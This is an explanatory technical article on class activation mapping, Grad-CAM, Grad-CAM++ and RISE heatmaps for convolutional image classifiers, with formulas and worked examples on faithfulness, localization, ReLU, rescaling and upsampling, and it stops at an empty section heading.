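# Class Activation Mapping and Randomized Input Sampling: Heatmap Explanations for Convolutional Image Classifiers

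## Convolutional image classifiers and what a heatmap is meant to show

Class activation mapping (CAM) and randomized input sampling for explanation (RISE) are methods for explaining an image classifier's output. Both produce a heatmap, an array of importance values laid over the image, which is meant to show which parts of the image led the classifier to a given class. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM, which computes the heatmap from values inside the network. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to a much wider range of networks. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced a method that treats the classifier as a black box, repeatedly hiding random parts of the image and recording how the output changes.

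People use these heatmaps to look for flaws in a classifier or its training data, and to locate objects in images without hand-drawn boxes. Researchers disagree about how far to rely on heatmaps for these purposes, and much of the disagreement depends on how a convolutional network classifies an image from its pixels.

### From pixels to feature maps

A classifier receives a photograph, such as one of a train on its tracks scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer runs a set of filters over these grids. A filter is a small array of weights, often 3 by 3. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the results. The weights are set by training and are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to vertical edges does so anywhere in the picture. The sums from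 one filter form a new grid, called a feature map or channel, and each position in that grid is a cell. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces every negative value with zero.

The next layer's filters take all of these feature maps as input, and each later layer does the same with the maps from the layer before it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) traced strong responses in an eight-layer network back to the pixels that caused them. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. One fifth-layer feature map responded to grass in the background and not to the objects in front of it. Training on image labels doesn't prevent this, because grass can help predict a label if the two appear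 together often enough.

The network shrinks its grids between groups of convolutions. The VGG networks, introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), do this with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block of cells and so halves the grid in both directions. Five such steps take its sides from 224 cells to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7. ResNet, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), passes through the same sizes, mostly by moving its filters two cells at a time. The number of grids grows as they shrink, and ResNet-50, the 50-layer version, ends with 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells.

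These late feature maps are coarse, but they keep the layout of the picture because every step so far combines only neighbouring cells. The top left cell still corresponds to the top left of the photograph. In a 7-by-7 grid, each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. VGG's last convolutional layer comes before the fifth pooling step, so its grid is 14 by 14 and each cell corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels. CAM-type heatmaps start at the resolution of the feature maps. Upsampling them to the size of the image by interpolation makes them look smoother but adds no detail.

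A cell's value also depends on pixels well outside its own block. The region of the image that can affect it is called its receptive field. After two 3-by-3 convolutions the field is 5 by 5 pixels, and after three it is 7 by 7. Pooling makes it grow faster. After all thirteen convolutions of VGG-16, a cell that stands for 16 by 16 pixels has a receptive field of 196 by 196, which is most of the picture. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) proves that in many cases a pixel's influence falls off from the centre of the field like a bell curve, so the pixels with real influence fill only a fraction of it. A hot cell over the locomotive therefore probably gets most of its value from the locomotive, but the track around it may have contributed too, and the heatmap doesn't show how much.

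### Two ways to end a network

The network must then turn its stack of small grids into one number per class. Designers do this in two ways, and much of what one can prove about CAM and Grad-CAM depends on which they choose.

GoogLeNet, ResNet and DenseNet use global average pooling, an idea from *Network In Network* (2013). The network replaces each feature map by the average of its cells, and a single linear layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of those averages:

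$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k \right)$$

Here $A_{ij}^k$ is the value of feature map $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ is the number of cells (49 in a 7-by-7 grid), $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. Each feature map has one weight per class, shared by all its cells, so shuffling the 49 cells of every feature map would not change the score for "train".

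AlexNet and VGG end in fully connected layers. VGG flattens its last feature maps into a list of 25,088 numbers (7 × 7 × 512) and feeds it to 4,096 units, each with its own weight for every number. That layer holds about 103 million of VGG-16's 138 million weights. Two more fully connected layers follow, the last with one unit per class. A wheel-like pattern can therefore raise the "train" score a lot at the bottom of the picture but have no effect on it, or lower it, at the top. The effect can also depend on what the other cells contain, because there are ReLUs between the layers. No single fixed weight connects a feature map to a class, so Grad-CAM uses an estimate instead.

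With either ending, the output is a list of class scores, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_d e^{S_d}}$$

The probability of a class depends on the scores of all classes. Suppose there are only two classes, and "train" scores 5 and "tram" 3. The probability of "train" is then 0.88. If the score for "tram" drops to 1, the probability of "train" rises to 0.98, although its own score is unchanged. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the score for this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Grad-CAM also uses the score, whereas RISE uses the probability, so the two methods explain slightly different quantities.

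### Faithfulness, localization and usefulness

Each heatmap is computed for one class. The photograph of the train can have one heatmap for "train" and another for "tram", regardless of which class the classifier ranks first. If the heatmap for "train" highlights the rails but not the locomotive, whether it is a good heatmap depends on what it was meant to show.

An engineer who wants to know which parts of an image the classifier used needs a faithful heatmap. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) sets a strict standard, requiring an explanation to pick out every region that substantially influences the output and no others. If the classifier recognises trains by their tracks, the heatmap that highlights the rails is faithful. Someone who wants to find the train needs good localization, which is the overlap between the heatmap and the region that people have marked as the object. The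 rail heatmap fails on that measure, while a heatmap that neatly covered the locomotive would be well localized but unfaithful to this classifier.

Other readers want to use the heatmap to predict when the classifier will go wrong, or to correct it. Whether the heatmap succeeds then depends partly on the reader. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that a coarse heatmap may be enough for an ordinary user, while a developer may need a full-resolution one that also shows the evidence against a class. Selvaraju and colleagues see a trade-off between making an explanation faithful and making it understandable, because a completely faithful explanation would describe the entire network, which nobody could take in.

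The train on its tracks is a real case. Samek and Müller describe a winning method from PASCAL VOC, an image recognition contest, that recognised trains by rails, boats by water and horses by a copyright tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, explain that this was a Fisher vector model, an older technique, and not a convolutional network. They confirmed the horse shortcut by cutting the tag out of horse pictures, which weakened the model's decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari, which changed the answer from car to horse. Removing the tag barely affected the convolutional network they also tested, but that network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of the image.

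Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, give some idea of how often this happens with CAM. For each of 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they grouped the regions that CAM highlighted by similar feature values, and a person marked each group as object or distractor. In 182 classes, at least one group was a distractor. Discarding the distractor groups raised localization accuracy for snowmobiles, which nearly always appear with snow, from 32% to 60%. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) explains why a person had to separate object from distractor. If water predicts the label "duck" better than a duck's feet do, then ranking patches by exactly how strongly they predict the label will still put the water above the feet.

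Improving a heatmap's localization need not improve its faithfulness. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour on MRI scans, once normally and once with an added penalty for Grad-CAM heatmaps that are inconsistent when the image changes position or scale. With the penalty, the hottest pixel fell inside the tumour in 36% of scans, up from 27%. Of three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The study used one dataset and one random seed, so the small changes in faithfulness mean little, but there is no sign that faithfulness rose along with localization.

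The results for pituitary tumours in that experiment are more troubling. Both networks classified about 94% or more of these tumours correctly, yet the heatmap's hottest pixel was inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. The networks may have used something else in the scan, which is possible in this dataset, or Grad-CAM may have highlighted the wrong place, and we can't tell which from a localization score.

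### Pixel gradients and grey patches

CAM, Grad-CAM and RISE built on two ideas from 2013. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman started from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. There the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image one can approximate it by a linear function whose weights are the gradient, meaning how much the class score changes per small change in each pixel. A single backward pass through the network, the procedure that also drives training, yields the gradient for every pixel at once. For the heatmap they took the largest absolute value over the three colour channels $r$ of the image $I$:

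$$M_{ij} = \max_r \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijr}} \right|$$

The method is fast and works at full resolution, but its heatmaps tend to be noisy, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). They also depend only weakly on the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that pixel-gradient heatmaps for the cat and for the dog in one photograph were nearly identical, although the example they print uses guided backpropagation, a modified form of the gradient. The gradient also measures the effect of a tiny change, which is not necessarily what a feature contributed, as Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) note in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*. Once a cue is so strong that more of it no longer raises the score, its gradient is close to zero, even if the classifier depends heavily on it.

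Zeiler and Fergus took a more direct approach, sliding a grey square across the image and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. On a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top answer became "tennis ball". On a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. The strongest feature map therefore does not always show which part of the image matters most to the classification.

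Patch occlusion needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, and it measures the effect of actually changing the image. However, moving a 32-pixel square across a 224-pixel image in steps of 8 takes 625 runs of the network, while the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. The user also has to choose the patch size, and a patch that suits a face may be too small to hide a locomotive. If either of two wheels is enough for the classifier, covering them one at a time will make both look unimportant. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the colour of the patch affects the result, and they point out that its edges can act as new features. RISE replaces the single patch with random combinations of hidden regions, while Grad-CAM keeps the gradient but takes it at the late feature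 maps.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can test localization by comparing a heatmap with an outline drawn by an annotator or a radiologist. Faithfulness has no such reference, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) observes, because the evidence a classifier relies on is internal and may not match anything a person would mark. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, using protocols that Eshghi and colleagues find still differ too much for easy comparison.

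| Evidence | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Derive from a method's formula what its heatmaps must or cannot show | Can the heatmap be faithful, and for which networks? |
| Classifiers whose evidence is known | Build or train a classifier so that they know in advance what it uses | Does the heatmap find that evidence? |
| Pixel removal | Hide or restore pixels in order of importance and track the class probability | Do the highlighted pixels affect the output, given what replaces them? |
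| Regions marked by people | Measure the overlap with boxes or outlines | Does the heatmap show where the object is? |
| Experiments with readers | Give people heatmaps and a task, such as predicting the classifier's errors | Do heatmaps help people to predict or correct the classifier? |
| Reports from use | Collect cases in which a heatmap exposed a flaw | Can heatmaps lead to real discoveries? (Such reports rarely reveal how often heatmaps mislead.) |

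## How class activation mapping and Grad-CAM make a heatmap

In a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the score for a class is a sum of contributions from the cells of the last feature maps. CAM computes each cell's contribution exactly and arranges these contributions in a grid. Grad-CAM uses gradients to estimate similar contributions in networks that end in other layers.

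### The class score as a grid

The score is the same whether one averages the feature maps before applying the class's weights or afterwards:

$$S_c - b_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k \right) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map. The average of its cells plus the constant $b_c$ equals the class score. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum instead of an average and set the constant to zero, so in their version the cells add up to the score.

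Suppose a tiny network has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, one that responds to chimneys and one that responds to car tyres:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The class "train" has weight 2 for the first and −1 for the second, and the constant is zero. Both feature maps average to 1, so the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. The heatmap is

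$$M = 2A^1 - A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & -2 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its four cells also average to 1. The chimney in the top left raises the score for "train", the tyres on the right lower it, and the bottom left cell has no effect.

Each class has its own weights for the same feature maps, so each class produces a different heatmap. For a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the heatmap for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, while the heatmap for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. The highlighted region is often only part of the object, such as the head of a hen or the plates of a barbell.

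One can also think of CAM as classifying each cell separately. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) points out that swapping the linear layer and the pooling leaves the network's output unchanged. The linear layer then gives every cell a score for every class, and the pooling averages those scores. CAM is the grid of scores before the averaging. The equality is exact, but it only covers the last step of the network, from feature maps to score, so it doesn't show which pixels gave a cell its value.

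### Rebuilding networks for CAM

To use CAM on AlexNet and VGG, Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers with a 1,024-filter convolutional layer, global average pooling and one linear layer. They then trained the altered networks further on the 1.3 million training images of ImageNet.

Zhou and colleagues also noticed that the heatmaps located objects better when the last grid was finer. GoogLeNet already had global average pooling, but its last grid was only 7 by 7, so they removed its later convolutional layers to get 14 by 14. The modified VGG also had a 14 by 14 grid, and the modified AlexNet had a 13 by 13 one. The trimmed GoogLeNet was better than the original at localization but worse at classification. They attributed the better localization to the finer grid, which is plausible, but the trimmed network also had a new layer and further training.

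The changes made the classifiers less accurate. The share of images for which the top answer was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG, from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two more convolutional layers brought AlexNet's error back down to 44.9%. For someone who wants an explanation, a bigger problem may be that the heatmap comes from the rebuilt network, so it can't show which parts of an image the original VGG used.

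Earlier work had located objects with global max pooling, which keeps only the largest cell of each feature map. Zhou and colleagues preferred the average because every cell affects it. If another cell of $A^1$ in the example rose from 0 to 3, the average would rise from 1 to 1.75, but the maximum would stay at 4. Training with average pooling therefore rewards a network for responding to all the distinctive parts of an object, whereas with max pooling, responding to one part is enough. When Zhou and colleagues trained GoogLeNet both ways, the two versions classified about equally well, but the one with average pooling localized objects slightly better.

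### Grad-CAM: weights from gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted heatmaps for networks as they are, without retraining. In place of the fixed weights that VGG lacks, Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the class score, averaged over each feature map. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the class score and the feature maps of a chosen convolutional layer, usually the last.
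2. Run the backward pass from the class score to that layer, with the signal set to 1 for the chosen class and 0 for all others. This gives a gradient for every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over the cells of each feature map to get its weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add them up, cell by cell.
5. Apply ReLU, which sets negative cells to zero.
6. Upsample the grid to the size of the image.

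In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* still teaches the method in the same form. The method needs no retraining because the backward pass works on any network with differentiable layers, which includes practically every network trained by gradient descent. Making a heatmap takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

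If the network does end in global average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM gives the CAM heatmap again. Raising one cell by a small amount raises the average of its feature map by $1/Z$ of that amount, and the score by $w_k^c/Z$ of it. The gradient is therefore the same in every cell, and so is its average:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z} \quad \Rightarrow \quad \alpha_k^c = \frac{w_k^c}{Z} \quad \Rightarrow \quad L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \frac{M_c}{Z} \right)$$

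In the example, $Z$ is 4, so the weights are 0.5 and −0.25 instead of 2 and −1. The weighted sum has 2 in the top left, 0 below it and −0.5 in both cells on the right. This is the CAM heatmap divided by 4, and ReLU then sets the negative cells to 0. The division doesn't change the picture, because programs rescale the heatmap before they display it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that people often write "Grad-CAM" when they mean CAM, and for a ResNet explained at its last layer the two are nearly the same.

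For VGG, the weights are only an approximation. Grad-CAM treats the fully connected layers as linear near the input image, then averages the gradients within each feature map. Suppose a 2×2 feature map has a gradient of 3 in the top left cell and −1 in each of the other three. The average is 0, so the map contributes nothing to the heatmap, even if only its top left cell is active and that cell raises the score. A later method, HiResCAM, avoids this by multiplying each cell by its own gradient.

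Selvaraju and colleagues also tried weighting each feature map by its largest gradient instead of its average gradient. The localization error on ImageNet hardly changed (60.0% against 59.7%), so that measure gives little reason to prefer either weight.

### What ReLU hides

Selvaraju and colleagues apply ReLU to keep only the features that raise the class score. They argue that negative cells probably belong to other classes in the image. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the dog's cells might lower the score for "tiger cat", and ReLU removes them from the cat's heatmap.

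In the small example, three of the four cells are zero after ReLU. Two of them had lowered the score and one had done nothing, but a reader can no longer tell them apart. The Grad-CAM cells 2, −0.5, 0 and −0.5 add up to the score of 1 before ReLU, but they add up to 2 afterwards. Because ReLU comes after the feature maps have been added together, a cell with strong evidence both for and against the class can also end up at zero and look empty.

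There is a further problem, which is that the classifier's predictions don't determine where zero lies. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, consider what happens if one adds the same amount to a feature map's weight for every class. All the scores rise equally and every probability stays the same, but the heatmap becomes brighter wherever that feature map is active. In the example, adding 2 to the tyre weight of every class turns the weight for "train" from −1 into 1, and the heatmap into

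$$M' = 2A^1 + A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The tyres now appear as evidence for "train", even though the classifier gives every image the same probabilities as before. A trained network has one particular set of weights, so its heatmap is not arbitrary in practice, but the sign of a cell depends partly on something that doesn't affect the network's answers.

Oh and Noh address this by training a second output layer on the same feature maps, with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, and computing the heatmap from that layer. This improved Grad-CAM's localization on ImageNet for VGG-16 but made it slightly worse for ResNet-50. The new heatmap also explains the second output layer rather than the one that classifies the images.

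Comparing two classes avoids the problem without any training. If one subtracts the heatmap for "tram" from the heatmap for "train" before applying ReLU, the added amount cancels, and what remains shows which cells favour one class over the other. Taking the gradient of the probability instead of the score has a similar effect, since

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = P_c \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} - \sum_d P_d \frac{\partial S_d}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \right)$$

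The bracket contains the gradient for the class minus an average of the gradients for all classes, weighted by their probabilities. A heatmap based on the probability therefore shows what favours the class over other likely classes, while one based on the score shows what raises the class's own score. A feature that supports "train" and "tram" equally can be bright in the score heatmap and absent from the probability heatmap.

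Grad-CAM is defined using the class score before softmax, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) reports that some implementations use the probability after softmax. The paper objects to this because the gradient of the probability tends to vanish when the classifier is nearly certain. If the gradients all shrink by the same factor, rescaling the heatmap corrects for it, unless they have been rounded to zero. Two programs that both offer "Grad-CAM" can therefore produce different heatmaps for the same network and image.

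### Choosing the layer

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between responding to parts of objects and keeping the layout of the image. Earlier layers have finer grids, but they respond to edges and textures that many classes share. In their tests on AlexNet and VGG-16, Grad-CAM's heatmaps for "tiger cat" became steadily worse at picking out the cat when computed from earlier layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, the heatmaps hardly changed between layers in the final group. They changed more where the grid changes size, and in earlier groups they no longer located the cat or the dog.

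Moving to an earlier layer also makes the weights less exact. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, identifies the layer directly before global average pooling as the case where averaging the gradients loses nothing, because all the gradients within a feature map are equal there. One layer earlier, the gradients can differ from cell to cell, even in a ResNet, because there is another convolution in between.

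Most users take the layer that their software suggests. For ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, the documentation of the widely used program pytorch-grad-cam, suggests the last block of the fourth group of layers, which gives a 7-by-7 grid. For VGG, it suggests the last module of the convolutional part. In the standard PyTorch version, this is the fifth pooling step, which also gives a 7-by-7 grid. Selvaraju and colleagues used the convolutional layer before it, which gives a 14-by-14 grid. Readers of a report that mentions only "Grad-CAM on VGG-16" therefore can't tell which of the two grids the heatmap came from.

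### Guided Grad-CAM

A 14-by-14 grid can show that the cat matters for "tiger cat", but not whether the stripes do. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, a variant of the pixel gradient. In the ordinary backward pass, a ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the gradient itself is negative. Guided backpropagation alone produces a sharp picture of the image's features, but the picture looks almost the same for every class.

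Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this drawing, pixel by pixel, by the upsampled Grad-CAM heatmap. For "tiger cat", the product showed the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and left out the dog beside it. Selvaraju and colleagues used these sharper pictures rather than the plain heatmaps in their experiments with people.

In Guided Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM determines which region remains, and guided backpropagation supplies the detail inside it. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, guided backpropagation is close to an edge detector, because its pictures keep their edges even when the network has random weights instead of trained ones. Guided Grad-CAM inherits this weakness, so the cat's stripes may appear in the picture because the classifier used them, or simply because a striped cat has many edges.

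### Evidence against a class, and other targets

Selvaraju and colleagues show part of what ReLU removes by reversing the sign of every gradient before averaging. Every weight then changes sign, and ReLU keeps only the cells that it would otherwise have set to zero. In the small example, the reversed heatmap is 0.5 in the two tyre cells and 0 elsewhere. They call this a counterfactual explanation because, they argue, removing what is in those regions would make the network more confident of the class. However, the gradient only predicts the effect of a small change, not the effect of removing a whole region.

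Grad-CAM can start from any output from which a backward pass can reach the feature maps, not only a class score. For a network that writes captions, Selvaraju and colleagues started from the logarithm of the caption's probability. When the caption was about people and kites, the heatmap covered every person and kite, although they were small. When the caption mentioned a man and a pizza, the heatmap covered both but not a nearby woman, whom the caption didn't mention.

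Selvaraju and colleagues applied the same method to networks that answer questions about images, starting from the score of one possible answer. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the heatmap for "red" highlighted its red lower part, the one for "yellow" its yellow cap, and the one for "yellow and red" the whole hydrant. Another network correctly answered "tennis ball" when asked what a person was hitting, but the heatmap did not highlight the ball, so they conclude that the network had guessed from the context. These heatmaps cover only the image, so they can't show how much of an answer came from the wording of the question.

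CAM also works for classes the network wasn't trained on, as long as the new output is a weighted sum of the pooled feature maps. Zhou and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the pooled values of their GoogLeNet and used the new weights to draw heatmaps. The heatmap for "cleaning the floor" highlighted the mop, and the one for "cooking" highlighted the pan and bowl. A classifier trained to separate 350 street photographs containing text from other outdoor scenes produced heatmaps that highlighted the text, though nobody had marked where the text was.

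The pytorch-grad-cam documentation also lists object detection, segmentation (labeling every pixel), and similarity between two images. In face recognition, an example of image similarity, the network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the backward pass starts from the similarity of the two lists.

### From grid to coloured picture

Several steps turn the grid into the smooth, coloured overlay that people see. *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020), a code example for the Keras library, shows a typical sequence. The code removes the softmax so that the gradient comes from the score, computes the grid, sets negative cells to zero and divides by the largest value. It then converts the numbers to colours from blue to red, stretches the coloured grid to the size of the photograph and overlays it at 40% strength.

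Dividing by the largest value sets the hottest cell to 1 in every heatmap, so a grid with a maximum of 8 and one with a maximum of 0.08 end up identical if their proportions are the same. In fchollet's photograph of a cat and a dog, the scores were 4.6 for "chow", a breed of dog, and 4.4 for "Egyptian cat". Both heatmaps contain a full-strength red spot, and each would still contain one even if its score had been tiny.

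A heatmap can look convincing even for a class to which the classifier assigns almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog, invisibly to a human viewer, so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about $10^{-20}$, yet the Grad-CAM heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the two animals. Selvaraju and colleagues interpret this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust. The heatmap's maximum value before rescaling does carry information, and they used it in one of their localization tests to decide whether a class was in the image.

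Programs differ in how they rescale. Kim and colleagues distinguish dividing by the maximum, with negative cells set to zero, from min-max rescaling, which stretches the range so that the lowest cell becomes 0 and the highest 1. The choice changes the CAM heatmap of the small example:

| Cell | What it did to the score | Before rescaling | Divided by the maximum | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (chimney) | Raised it | 8 | 1 | 1 |
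| Bottom left | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Top right (tyre) | Lowered it | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right (tyre) | Lowered it | −2 | 0 | 0 |

With min-max rescaling, a cell that had no effect looks like weak evidence for the class. This may explain a disagreement about ReLU. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls ReLU unnecessary because CAM's rescaling drops negative values anyway, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that leaving it out raised the localization error from 60% to 75%. If a program divides by the maximum and ignores negative cells, ReLU changes nothing. With min-max rescaling it matters a lot, because without it neutral cells can rise above the threshold that separates object from background. In the example, the neutral cell reaches 0.2, which is above the threshold of 15% of the maximum that Selvaraju and colleagues used in their localization test.

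A single extreme cell can also hide the differences between the others. If one cell is 100 and the rest lie between 1 and 10, rescaling puts the rest between 0.01 and 0.1, where they all look the same blue. The range of values also varies considerably between images, according to *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021), so the same shade can represent very different contributions in two images.

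Kim and colleagues tried to explain what a rescaled CAM value means and called their best explanation "hardly communicable even to experts in image recognition systems". Their alternative, CALM, replaces the end of the network so that each cell holds the probability that the class is correct and its cue lies in that cell. These values add up to the probability of the class and need no rescaling. Like CAM on VGG, CALM requires retraining the network and often reduces its accuracy somewhat.

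### What upsampling adds

Stretching a 7-by-7 grid to 224 by 224 pixels turns 49 numbers into 50,176. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest four cells. This produces soft contours that depend only on the grid, even though they seem to follow the object. *F-CAM* (2021) points out that interpolation ignores colour and texture, so the edge of a hot region need not coincide with any edge in the image. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, which repeats each cell's value, would leave the 49 blocks visible. Details smaller than a cell can also be lost. Selvaraju and colleagues found that even a 14-by-14 heatmap missed bicycles, probably because their frames are so thin.

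Placing each cell's value on the image is harder. Upsampling colours the block of pixels beneath a cell, although the cell's value comes from a larger area. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) therefore spreads each value over the image in a bell curve, matched to the area that influences the cell most. The resulting heatmap is blurrier but arguably more faithful. The method still assumes that this area is centred on the cell. Training doesn't ensure this, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes, because it only corrects the total over all cells. A network that labels every pixel is instead corrected at each position during training.

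Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested the assumption directly. They changed the image in 500 small steps to push all the feature values at one cell of the last 7-by-7 grid towards zero, then recorded which pixels had changed. In a ResNet-101 given a photo of a bear, some cells depended on a small area such as an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. They repeated the test with three face recognition networks of different depths. In the shallowest, each cell depended mainly on the part of the face beneath it. In the two deeper ones, cells in the top row depended on the middle of the face.

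Zhang and Günther conclude that CAM-type heatmaps are unreliable for deep networks. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a few printed examples. Also, the pixels that can most easily push a cell towards zero aren't necessarily the ones that produced its value. But if cells often depend on areas to one side of them, a bell curve centred on the cell would put the colour in the wrong place too.

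## Other ways of weighting the feature maps

Since Grad-CAM, researchers have proposed dozens of other ways to combine feature maps into a heatmap. In August 2026, Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on such methods and gave their common form as

$$L_c = h\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

where $h$ is usually ReLU. The papers differ mainly in how they compute the weight $\alpha_k^c$ and in which layer they take the feature maps from.

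Most of the well-known variants try to correct a particular fault of Grad-CAM. CAM's weights are exact for a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so a formula that gives different weights for such a network can't better measure what each cell contributes to the score, though it may still be useful for something else.

### Several objects of the same class

If a photograph contains several dogs, Grad-CAM may highlight one and leave the others faint. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, attribute this to the averaging of the gradients. In their example, three feature maps on an 80-cell grid respond to different parts of the picture, in 15, 4 and 2 cells. The gradient is 1 in every active cell and 0 elsewhere, so Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The two-cell region ends up less than a seventh as bright as the 15-cell region, although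 each of its cells matters just as much.

Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. To find the coefficients, Chattopadhyay and colleagues write the output as a weighted sum of the pooled feature maps, differentiate twice and solve. This brings in second and third derivatives. They avoid computing these separately by using the exponential of the class score, because in a network of linear layers and ReLUs the higher derivatives are then simple powers of the ordinary gradient $g$. One backward pass is therefore enough, as in Grad-CAM. Apart from a factor that is the same for every feature map, their formula simplifies to

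$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(g_{ij}^k)}{2 + g_{ij}^k \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k}, \qquad g_{ij}^k = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

In the 80-cell example the weights become 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. The aim was to make them equal, and they are much closer than before, though they still differ.

The formula's effect depends on the size of the second term in the denominator. If that term is small compared with 2, every coefficient is about one half, and the weight is about half the sum of the positive gradients. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) argues for this equivalence in its title. If the term is large, each cell with a positive gradient adds roughly the same amount, regardless of the gradient's size. Suppose two 2-by-2 feature maps each have cells that sum to 4, and their CAM weights are 2 and 20. Grad-CAM++ gives them weights of 0.50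 and 0.91, so a feature that counts ten times as much towards the class gets less than twice the weight. The formula brings out the small dog, but it can also hide real differences in importance.

Grad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues want to show the features that raise the score. In the train example from the previous section, this changes the tyre map's weight from −0.25 to 0. Evidence against a class no longer cancels evidence for it, so a cell can stay bright even if it lowers the score overall.

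### Weights derived from axioms

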